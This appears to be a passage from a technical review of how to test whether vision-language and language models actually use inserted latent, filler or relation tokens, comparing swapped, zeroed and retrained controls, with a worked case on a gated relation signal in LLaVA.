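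Tokens without content began as a way to improve models, and researchers later adopted them as controls. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues inserted a "pause" token at random places in the training text and never trained the model to predict it. According to Brauer and colleagues, pause tokens helped on many tests when training included them from the start, but gave mixed results when they were added only during fine-tuning. Researchers at first found that replacing written reasoning with dots did not help commercial models. More recent models do benefit from filler. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require three linked facts rose from 18% to 34%.

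### Changes at inference and retrained controls

Changing the slots of a finished model tests whether that model depends on their content. Training another model without the content tests whether the content made the model better. The results can differ, so both tests are worth running:

| Effect of swapping the content at inference | Lead over the retrained control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
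| Accuracy falls | Yes | The model uses the content and gains from it |
| Accuracy falls | No | The model uses the content but could have done as well without it |
| No change | Yes | The gain came from training, or from something that all the signals share |
| No change | No | The content makes little difference to accuracy |

Viveiros and colleagues ran both tests on LanteRn, a method that trains a vision-language model to use latent tokens derived from a helper image, usually a crop of the original. For the retrained control, they used the same data and number of tokens but replaced the latent tokens with placeholders. They then repeated the experiment with two kinds of training data that made the latent tokens more useful. In one, they hid the relevant part of the original image, so only the latent tokens contained it. In the other, the task was to rotate a Tetris-like shape in the same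 way as an example, and the helper image showed the rotation.

| Training data | Correct latent tokens | Tokens replaced at inference | Retrained with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image visible | 79% | 78–80% | 79% |
| Relevant part hidden | 75% | 59–61% | 59% |
| Shape rotation | 86% | 25–30% | 34% |

With the whole image visible, neither test showed a benefit from the content. The other two rows are positive controls, which show that both tests can detect use when the content helps. The held-out set for the image questions had 300 items, so a difference of a few points is still possible despite the tie at 79%.

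In the rotation task, replacing the latent tokens at inference lowered accuracy by 56 to 61 points, to about the 25% expected from guessing. The model retrained with placeholders did slightly better, scoring 52 points below the model with its latent tokens intact. A model trained without the latent content can learn to use other cues, while one that has learned to rely on that content may fail when it is removed.

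These results used latent tokens computed from the correct helper image. The rotation model could use these informative tokens but could not produce them itself. When it had to generate its own, its accuracy was only 33%.

### A model that needs its latent tokens

LIVR gives its latent tokens no helper image. For the first four epochs of training, a mask stops the prompt and answer tokens from attending to the image, so visual information can reach the answer only through the latent tokens. The last six epochs use ordinary attention. Li and colleagues compared this with a control that had the same 16 latent tokens but used ordinary attention for all ten epochs.

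The box task has 122 test items, and the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers:

| Test condition | LIVR | Matched-capacity control |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.6% (102) | 79.5% (97) |
| Latent tokens removed | 76.2% (93) | 79.5% (97) |
| Image visible only through the latent tokens | 70.5% (86) | 43.4% (53) |

Removing the latent tokens lowered LIVR's accuracy by 7.4 points, or nine items, and left the control's accuracy unchanged. LIVR led the control by only 4.1 points, or five items. Li and colleagues do not report how many items changed in each direction. Even if the control got no item right that LIVR got wrong, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.06, so this lead could be due to chance. The nine-item drop would be significant at the 5% level if at most four items went from wrong to right.

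The clearest evidence is in the last row, where LIVR leads by 33 items. The control scored about as well as guessing between the two boxes, so its latent tokens held little visual information that it could use. LIVR's score fell to 43.4% when Li and colleagues removed the latent tokens while keeping the image hidden.

The attention measurements agreed with these results. Averaged over all heads, layers and positions, attention from the answer tokens to the latent tokens was 0.076 in LIVR and 0.028 in the control. But the masked stage of training forces the answer tokens to read from the latent tokens, which could raise this attention on its own. The control's latent tokens also received some attention, even though removing them did not change its accuracy. The agreement is encouraging, but two models are too few to show that attention tracks use in general.

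Li and colleagues also tested whether other additions could explain the gain. In two further tasks, the model had to find matching points in two images, either on the same part of a similar object or on a part that serves the same function.

| Training | Boxes | Same part | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 61.2% | 58.9% |
| LIVR | 83.6% | 64.7% | 67.8% |
| Latent tokens without the mask | 79.5% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
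| Mask without latent tokens | 80.3% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Image repeated | 78.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Image repeated, with the mask | 77.9% | 61.9% | 56.8% |

LIVR did much better than any of the controls on the function task. Over all three tasks, LIVR answered 291 of 407 items correctly and the matched-capacity control answered 267. The function task accounts for 14 of the 24 additional correct answers.

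The comparison does not match tuning effort between LIVR and the control. Li and colleagues chose the number of latent tokens and the training schedule by comparing settings on these three tasks, and the accuracies they report for those settings appear to come from the same test items. They report no similar search for the control. With 4, 8 or 32 latent tokens instead of 16, LIVR's lead shrinks to one or two items on the box task but remains on the function task.

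### Training with the wrong content

Another way to match capacity is to train the same module on content that belongs to other examples. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) did this with a module that lets flan-t5-small, a small language model, attend to vectors for concepts related to a question. Only the module was trained. One version received each question's own concepts, and the other received a different question's concepts during both training and testing.

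They measured answers by F1, here based on word overlap with the correct answer. Without the module, the model scored 0.188 on 200 questions.

| Concepts and training | F1 | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 1 epoch | 0.195 | +0.008 | −0.002 to 0.021 |
| Mismatched, 1 epoch | 0.195 | +0.008 | −0.002 to 0.021 |
| Real, 3 epochs | 0.221 | +0.033 | 0.007 to 0.062 |
| Mismatched, 3 epochs | 0.213 | +0.025 | −0.003 to 0.056 |

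After three epochs, mismatched concepts produced about three-quarters of the gain that real concepts did. The gain was significant with real concepts and not with mismatched ones, but the difference between the two gains was only 0.008, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.020 and p = 0.09. This is too weak to show that the right concepts increased the gain.

Duggal and colleagues then gave the module a better measure of each concept's relevance. The difference between real and mismatched concepts rose to 0.010 (p = 0.05), but it came from just eight questions. When they repeated the test with the larger flan-t5-base, both versions scored 0.281, and 198 of the 200 answers were identical.

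The module's attention weights did not show this. After one epoch, the module gave each relevant concept about 3.5 times as much attention as each irrelevant one. The average attention per concept was the same when the concepts came from another question, so the preference must have come from features of the concepts themselves rather than from how well they suited the question.

They found a similar problem with another mechanism, which added a bias to the attention scores between tokens linked to related concepts. The model gave relevant pairs of tokens 2.758 times as much attention as irrelevant ones with the bias on, and 2.759 times as much with it off. The average bias was 0.002, while the scores it modified had a standard deviation of 4.30, and no answer changed. The original model already favoured the relevant tokens, partly because they tended to be close together.

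A later version of the bias, which depended on each concept's relevance to the question, raised F1 by 0.010. F1 rose by the same amount in a control in which Duggal and colleagues shuffled the relevance features among the tokens.

The results do not show that concept vectors are useless in general. The concepts were short labels, and the passages in the prompt already contained most of their information, so the module had little to add. Both models were also small, with 77 million and 250 million parameters.

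### Slots, markers and the place attention falls

Latent tokens usually come between two special tokens that mark the start and end of the block. These markers are learned too, so they can contribute to a gain that researchers attribute to the latent tokens. Guo and colleagues tested the markers and the latent tokens separately in six vision-language models, one from each of two training stages of ILVR, Monet and their own method, MVH.

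They replaced the slot contents with zeros, noise or fixed vectors, and in another test they zeroed the markers. They called a question "uniquely solved" if a model answered it correctly with the whole block but missed it without the block. They then removed only the slots, kept the markers, and counted how many of these questions the model still solved. The first two columns are averages over four benchmarks, and the last is the range across them.

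| Model | Points lost with slots replaced | Points lost with markers zeroed | Uniquely solved questions kept by markers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, stage 1 | 1.3 | 58.5 | 78–100% |
| MVH, stage 2 | 1.2 | 37.8 | 91–100% |
| ILVR, stage 1 | 0.3 | 65.1 | 100% |
| ILVR, stage 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 83–100% |
| Monet, stage 1 | 2.7 | −0.2 | 45–90% |
| Monet, stage 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0–62% |

Changing the slot contents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. With only the markers, the MVH and ILVR models still answered most of their uniquely solved questions correctly. The figures for the second stage of Monet are unreliable because it had only 61 such questions, including two on each of two benchmarks.

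A loss of 2.7 points is small relative to the first-stage Monet model's accuracy of 66.5%, but it is larger than the model's 0.7-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 65.8%. The model's accuracy also fell on all four benchmarks when Guo and colleagues replaced the slot contents. This may be because the replacements disrupted the model or because the slots held something useful.

Guo and colleagues also inserted slot states from a run on another question, the donor, to avoid unnatural vectors. The models then gave the donor question's answer in 5.3 to 12.7% of cases, which the researchers compare with a chance rate of 25%. That baseline is too high, because a model unaffected by the swap would mostly keep its own answer. With four options, an accuracy of 67% and evenly spread errors, it would give any particular wrong answer about 11% of the time. The results are consistent with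 a model unaffected by the swap, but a comparison with the unswapped run would be a better test.

With the markers zeroed, the two first-stage models with the biggest losses began producing one latent block after another without stopping. The markers seem to control when the model enters and leaves latent mode, so the large losses do not mean that the markers hold visual information.

The second-stage ILVR model shows the risk of relying on a single control. Removing its whole block (the absent control) lowered the score by about 11 points, but replacing the slots lowered it by only 0.6 and zeroing the markers by 0.1. An experimenter who ran only the absent control might have attributed the whole drop to the slot contents.

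Guo and colleagues also tested whether the slots help by directing the model's attention to the right part of the image. The MVH and ILVR models concentrated their attention on a smaller part of the image while producing latent tokens than while answering. If this focus explains the gain, then moving the model's attention to the same part during the answer should recover some of the gain without any latent tokens.

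One experiment removed the latent block and changed only how the answer tokens distributed their attention over the image, keeping total attention to the image constant. It used the uniquely solved questions from V*, a test of finding small details in large images. One condition copied the distribution from the latent tokens. A control concentrated attention equally but on random locations, and a third condition put attention on the correct part of the image.

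| Model | Questions | Copied from latent tokens | Random locations | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, stage 1 | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH, stage 2 | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR, stage 1 | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

Copying the attention recovered correct answers on 36 to 47% of the questions. Concentrating attention on random places did nearly as well, so the recovery alone is not good evidence that the location matters. Copying did 3 to 6 points better, but the 95% intervals for these differences all include zero. With so few questions, a real advantage is still possible.

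Part of the recovery may not depend on attention being concentrated. The models had missed every one of these questions without the latent block, so any change that altered some answers could only raise the score. Another useful control would be to spread the attention more widely and count how many questions the models then answer correctly.

### Dummy tokens in other models

Several other tests also indicate that latent tokens often contribute little through their content. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, gave every latent token in Monet the same fixed vector, regardless of its position or the question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. In Mirage, a model trained to plan routes, they replaced the latent tokens with noise that had the same mean and standard deviation,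 and this also made little difference. Accuracy fell sharply only when they set the vectors close to zero in one version of the model, which then repeated itself.

Viveiros and colleagues tested released versions of Monet, ILVR, LanteRn and LVR on two benchmarks. They tried several uninformative replacements, including noise, zeros and latent tokens from an unrelated image. For every model and benchmark, at least one replacement kept accuracy within 2 points of normal. Even one such replacement shows that the original content was not needed for that accuracy, though choosing the best of several makes a small loss easier to miss. Guo and colleagues extended their slot test to LVR and two versions of Mirage, and found an average loss of at most 0.3 points.

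These results are not fully independent, because the three groups reused many of the same models and all three tested Monet. Most of these models were also trained on helper images that repeat information in the original image. Viveiros and colleagues cite research on text-only models in which latent tokens mattered little for logical reasoning but more for mathematics.

Models seem to learn to use an inserted signal when they can't easily get the information elsewhere. In the exceptions, LIVR's mask and the hidden image regions in the LanteRn experiment made the latent tokens the only way for necessary visual information to reach the answer during training, and the rotation task made them the easiest way. An experimenter should therefore check how much of the signal's content the rest of the input already supplies.

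### When a control misleads

A control that trains badly makes the signal look more useful than it is. Li and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which trains only a few input vectors, on the tasks they used for LIVR. It reached 71.3% on the box task and 36.3% on the function task, far below ordinary fine-tuning. If prompt tuning were the only baseline, LIVR would seem to add 12 and 32 points, respectively. A matched-capacity control should do at least about as well as ordinary training on the same data, and if it doesn't, the experimenter should tune it before drawing conclusions.

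An added module can lower a model's performance even without the signal. The first version of Duggal and colleagues' concept module included a normalisation step that rescaled the residual stream. F1 fell from 0.188 to 0.003 before any training, and closing the gate that admits the concept vectors made no difference. After they removed this step, the model with the untrained module gave exactly the same answers as the original. Anyone who adds a module can check for this match before training, and should also train each version with several random seeds.

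A model can also use the empty slots in a control. When Brauer and colleagues added filler after a question, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position to the question dropped from 15.8% to 3–4% in one layer, and 13–18% went to the filler. To test whether the filler was passing on information from the question, they took pairs of questions that asked for different facts plus the same number, and copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one run to the other. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the question they copied from rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

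The filler's form also mattered. Counting sequences and the alphabet helped about as much as dots, but scrambled versions were roughly 10 points worse on one task. The choice of filler can therefore change the baseline, even when the filler has no relevant content.

If the control learns to use its positions in this way, its accuracy rises and the signal's lead over it shrinks. The remaining lead still fairly measures how much the content adds beyond what the model could do with the same positions. But it can understate how much the trained model depends on the content, so a small lead doesn't show that the model ignores the signal.

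## A worked case with relation signals in a vision-language model

Few studies report attention, outcome contrasts and a matched control for the same signal. *The Gate Always Closes* reports all three for a signal that describes spatial relations in an image, such as one region lying inside another or to its left.

Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (*HyperVis*, 2026) had earlier added this signal to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.9% on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from a slightly altered one. They took the rise as evidence that the signal encodes relations. But on GQA, a large set of questions about images, accuracy was 34.8% with the signal, against 60.4% for the original model.

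### The signal and its gate

The relation signal reaches the language model in four steps:

1. Take 36 rectangular regions of the image. In training, these were boxes from GQA's annotations.
2. For every ordered pair of regions, compute a vector from the regions' appearance, relative position and relative size.
3. Keep the four vectors closest to a learned query vector.
4. Convert these to the format of the language model's input and insert them between the image and the question.

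A gate controls how strongly the four vectors enter by multiplying them all by a single number $g$ between −1 and 1, which starts at zero. Training on 943,000 questions adjusts the gate, the relation module and a small adapter, while the rest of the model stays fixed. If the relations help to predict answers, we would expect training to move the gate away from zero.

Farazi and colleagues trained many versions, and three are especially useful here:

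- The size-normalised gated model rescales the vectors to the typical length of a word's vector before applying the gate.
- The un-normalised gated model skips the rescaling. In *HyperVis*, the unscaled vectors were about 36 times as long as those of ordinary words.
- The ungated model rescales the vectors but has no gate, so they always enter at full strength.

### Why the gate value misleads

After training, the gate was at −0.154 in the size-normalised gated model and +0.005 in the un-normalised one. At first sight, these values suggest that the normalised model admits a little of the signal and the un-normalised one almost none. The gate also stayed close to zero in two other models, in all 15 runs on Qwen2-VL-7B and all three on InternVL3-8B.

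This reading overlooks a rescaling step inside the model. LLaVA normalises each position's vector before every layer. If a slot holds the vector $g\,t$, the first layer receives

$$\frac{g\,t}{\sqrt{g^2 m^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

up to a learned scale. Here $m$ is the root-mean-square size of the components of $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Once $gm$ is well above $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the gate cancels out and the layer receives a vector of standard length. By the calculation of Farazi and colleagues, the crossover for the un-normalised vectors is at a gate of about 0.003. At 0.005, the first layer therefore receives a vector about 86% as long as it would with the gate wide open, since $1/\sqrt{1 + (0.003/0.005)^2} \approx 0.86$.

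The normalisation also makes the gate hard to train. It multiplies the gradient by about 316 near zero, but this amplification falls sharply beyond 0.003. The gate may therefore have stayed near zero because training stalled there rather than because the signal was useless.

Larger gate values can instead overstate how much a model uses a signal. In another design, Farazi and colleagues turned the relations into a bias on the attention scores between parts of the image. In two models with this design, the learned gates let through about 41% and 44% of the bias. Even at three times its learned strength, the bias changed accuracy on relational questions by only +1.0 and +0.1 points, and both intervals include zero.

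### Attention to the slots

Farazi and colleagues measured attention from the answer side to the four slots on 100 relational questions, averaging over all heads and layers. In the size-normalised gated model, the slots received 26.1% of the attention, 39.9 times the chance level of 0.65%. This might suggest that the model relied heavily on the relations.

But the same slots received 37.5 times the attention expected by chance when they held zero vectors. The pattern across layers was nearly the same, with little attention in the first layer, a broad peak in the middle and little again in the last. The slots appear to act as attention sinks, as learned prefix tokens often do, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*.

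When Farazi and colleagues forced the gate fully open, to +1, attention fell to 2.2 times chance. They conclude that the attention is a property of the slot, not of the signal. The fall is hard to interpret, however, because this model's learned gate was negative, so forcing it to +1 reversed the direction of every vector as well as strengthening the content.

Sorting all eight gated models by their learned gate suggests that the reversal matters. The attention figures are multiples of chance.

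| Model | Learned gate | Zero vectors | Learned gate applied | Gate forced to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-normalised, never emptied in training | −0.362 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 1.7 |
| Soft prompt, first run | −0.196 | 36.8 | 37.7 | 2.1 |
| Size-normalised gated | −0.154 | 37.5 | 39.9 | 2.2 |
| Larger adapter, second run | −0.030 | 16.3 | 17.7 | 2.0 |
| Un-normalised gated | +0.005 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 11.1 |
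| Larger adapter, first run | +0.024 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Soft prompt, second run | +0.119 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Relations computed in flat space | +0.185 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 9.6 |

Attention fell to about twice chance in all four models with a negative gate and stayed at 9.6 times chance or more in all four with a positive one. The two soft-prompt runs differed greatly, as did the two larger-adapter runs, and the gates in each pair had opposite signs. Forcing the negative gates to −1 would separate the effect of strength from the effect of reversal.

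The slot alone can't determine the attention either, because changing the vectors in the same slots lowered it from 39.9 times chance to 2.2 times. The comparison with zero vectors does show that attention at the learned gate can be high even when the vectors carry no content.

### Outcome contrasts in the two gated models

Farazi and colleagues measured the content effect at each model's learned gate, using the same 1,000 relational questions:

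| Model | Attention at learned gate | Content effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-normalised gated | 39.9 times chance | +0.3 points | −0.5 to +1.2 |
| Un-normalised gated | 36.7 times chance | −6.7 points | −8.4 to −5.0 |

The two models gave their slots similar attention, but only the model whose gate was closer to zero showed a clear effect.

The result for the size-normalised gated model is strong evidence that the effect on accuracy is negligible. The whole interval would fit inside an equivalence margin of ±2 points, and the same test easily detected the effect in the other model.

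The near-zero average also probably doesn't hide many changes that cancel out. Given the formula for a paired standard error, the interval is narrow enough to imply that only about 20 of the 1,000 answers changed between right and wrong. For the un-normalised gated model, the same calculation gives about 80 changes, with roughly 73 answers becoming wrong and 7 becoming right.

The un-normalised recipe gave a different result in Qwen2-VL-7B. Its gates also ended near zero, but forcing one to a much higher setting changed accuracy on 5,308 relational questions by only 0.17 points, with an interval from −0.21 to +0.53. Gates therefore ended near zero both in LLaVA, where the signal was harmful, and in Qwen, where it apparently had no effect.

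### Empty slots, soft prompts and larger adapters

Empty slots also lowered relational accuracy by 2 to 5 points in every prefix design trained with the small adapter. Adding this slot effect to the content effect gives a total of roughly −2 to −5 points for the size-normalised gated model and −9 to −12 for the un-normalised one, so both would do better on these questions without the slots.

Unfamiliarity with zero vectors probably doesn't explain why the size-normalised gated model did worse with empty slots than with no slots. The slots were always present in training and had a 50% chance of being emptied, so the model was trained with empty slots but never without slots.

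The main matched-capacity control was a soft prompt with the same gate and number of parameters. Its vectors started from random values and contained no information about the image. In the first run, the soft prompt drew 37.7 times the attention expected by chance at its learned gate, so attention of this size doesn't require relations either. The soft prompt lowered relational accuracy by about 3 points compared with removing it, while the size-normalised relation prefixes lowered it by 7 to 15 points.

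The soft prompt also weakens the earlier evidence that the signal helped. It scored 77.0% on SugarCrepe, 3.3 points above the original model, so about half of the 6.25-point gain in *HyperVis* can be achieved without any relations.

*HyperVis* had also reported that ordinary adapter training lowered GQA accuracy to 57.2%, while training with the relation module and then removing its tokens gave 61.0%. Training with the soft prompt seems to avoid the loss too. When Farazi and colleagues removed the slots from all their models, those trained with relations or the soft prompt all scored within 0.6 points of the original model on relational questions.

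The larger adapter, with 40.0 million parameters instead of 8.4 million, tested whether the gates stayed near zero because the model had too few trainable parameters to learn to use the signal. The gates still ended at +0.024 and −0.030, and attention to the slots was less than half its level in the size-normalised gated model. A figure such as "40 times chance" therefore depends on which parts of the model the experimenter trained, even when the gate is near zero.

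### Opposite effects on answers and captions

The ungated model's results depend heavily on which outcome is measured. Farazi and colleagues multiplied its relation vectors by different strengths and tested it on 2,000 general GQA questions and 2,000 SugarCrepe pairs. The changes are relative to zero vectors, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Strength | GQA | Change | SugarCrepe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
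| 0 | 60.8% | – | 75.8% | – |
| 0.3 | 61.5% | +0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) | 77.5% | +1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |
| 1 (as trained) | 48.5% | −12.3 (−14.1 to −10.5) | 85.2% | +9.3 (7.8 to 10.8) |
| −1 | 61.2% | +0.4 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 75.3% | −0.5 (−1.1 to 0.1) |
| Slots removed | 61.3% | +0.4 (−0.9 to 1.7) | 75.2% | −0.7 (−1.5 to 0.1) |

At full strength, the same content made the model's answers much worse but greatly improved its choice of captions. It also raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points, relative to zero vectors, on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present.

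Farazi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two main tests work. In SugarCrepe, the model compares the probabilities of two captions for the same image, so a disturbance that lowers both equally cancels out. To answer a question, the model has to produce the right word, and the same disturbance may make a wrong word the most probable. This explains why caption results could avoid getting worse, but not why they improved.

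The improvement extends beyond relations. On the full SugarCrepe test, accuracy on items whose wrong caption changed a relation rose from 75.0% in the original model to 85.1%. It rose much more, from 47.0% to 69.3%, on items whose wrong caption added an object not in the image.

Reversing the vectors in the ungated model removed both the damage and the improvement, so their direction matters there. With the un-normalised prefix from *HyperVis*, the SugarCrepe score was 79.9% with the original vectors, 80.3% with reversed vectors and 73.4% with zeros. It would be surprising if a model could read relations equally well from reversed vectors, so most of the gain over zeros probably has another cause.

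Differences in vector length don't fully explain the damage to answers either. At full strength and with the same choice of regions, the *HyperVis* model scored 50.4% on GQA, while the ungated model with rescaled vectors scored 48.5%.

### Can attention indicate use at all?

Farazi and colleagues conclude that attention to reserved positions cannot indicate use in either direction. Results from the two gated models support this, but the ungated model is a partial exception. Its slots received 13.4 times chance attention when they held zero vectors and 20.6 times when they held the relation vectors, and the content had a large effect. Inferring from this rise in attention that the content mattered would have been correct.

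They would not have known whether it helped or harmed. The same content lowered accuracy on questions and raised it on captions.

The rise in attention doesn't indicate the size of the effect either. It was 7.2 times chance in the ungated model, 2.4 in the size-normalised gated model and 1.2 in the un-normalised one. The un-normalised model lost 6.7 points despite having the smallest rise, while the size-normalised model showed no clear effect. When Farazi and colleagues forced the un-normalised model's gate fully open, attention fell from 36.7 to 11.1 times chance, but the damage got worse and the model could no longer generate sensible answers.

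The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that average attention to a slot sometimes changes when the slot's content affects the output, but does not reliably indicate whether there is an effect, its size or its direction.

### Limits of the evidence

The attention measurements cover only 100 relational questions and have no confidence intervals, so the small rises in the gated models could be noise. Averaging over heads may also hide a few heads that respond to the relations. For the ungated model, the attention and accuracy figures come from different kinds of question.

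Most of the LLaVA models were trained only once. For the runs that Farazi and colleagues repeated, the standard deviation of relational accuracy was only about 0.2 points, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain losses of 6.7 or 12.3 points.

The choice of image regions is a more serious limit. The test images have no annotated boxes, so Farazi and colleagues used a fixed six-by-six grid of regions instead. The regions are all the same size, none contains another, and their relative positions are the same in every image, so only their appearance differs between images. The grid therefore leaves out much of what the relation module learned to represent, including containment, which was a central part of its training.

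Replacing the boxes can change accuracy greatly. With no regions, the *HyperVis* module produces the same four vectors for every image, and GQA accuracy was 34.7%. This almost exactly matches the figure *HyperVis* originally reported, which suggests the original test measured the effect of constant vectors, not of relations. Accuracy was 50.4% with the grid and 59.9% with the slots removed.

The effect in the size-normalised gated model might therefore not be negligible with real boxes, and unfamiliar inputs might partly explain the harm in the other two models. Testing on some annotated images held out from training would settle both questions.

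The contrasts also lack a swapped control, so they don't show whether it matters that the vectors describe the right image.

### What a study should report

A reader should expect a short report with these items from any study that claims a model uses, or ignores, an inserted signal:

1. The number and position of the slots, the added parameters and the training data, for both the model under test and its matched-capacity control.
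2. The main outcome and the equivalence margin, both chosen before looking at the results.
3. The outcome on the same items with the signal on, swapped, zeroed and absent.
4. Paired differences with 95% intervals, and the number of items that changed in each direction.
5. The same outcome for a control retrained without the informative signal.
6. A second outcome of a different kind, such as free answers alongside a choice between captions.
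7. The number of training runs, and any difference between the signals in training and those in testing.
8. If the study reports attention, the chance level, the figure for zeroed slots and the spread across heads, measured on the items used for the outcome.
9. A verdict that names the outcome and the direction of the effect. "The relation vectors lowered accuracy on relational questions by 6.7 points compared with empty slots" is a claim that others can check, whereas "the model attends to the relations" leaves open whether they made any difference.
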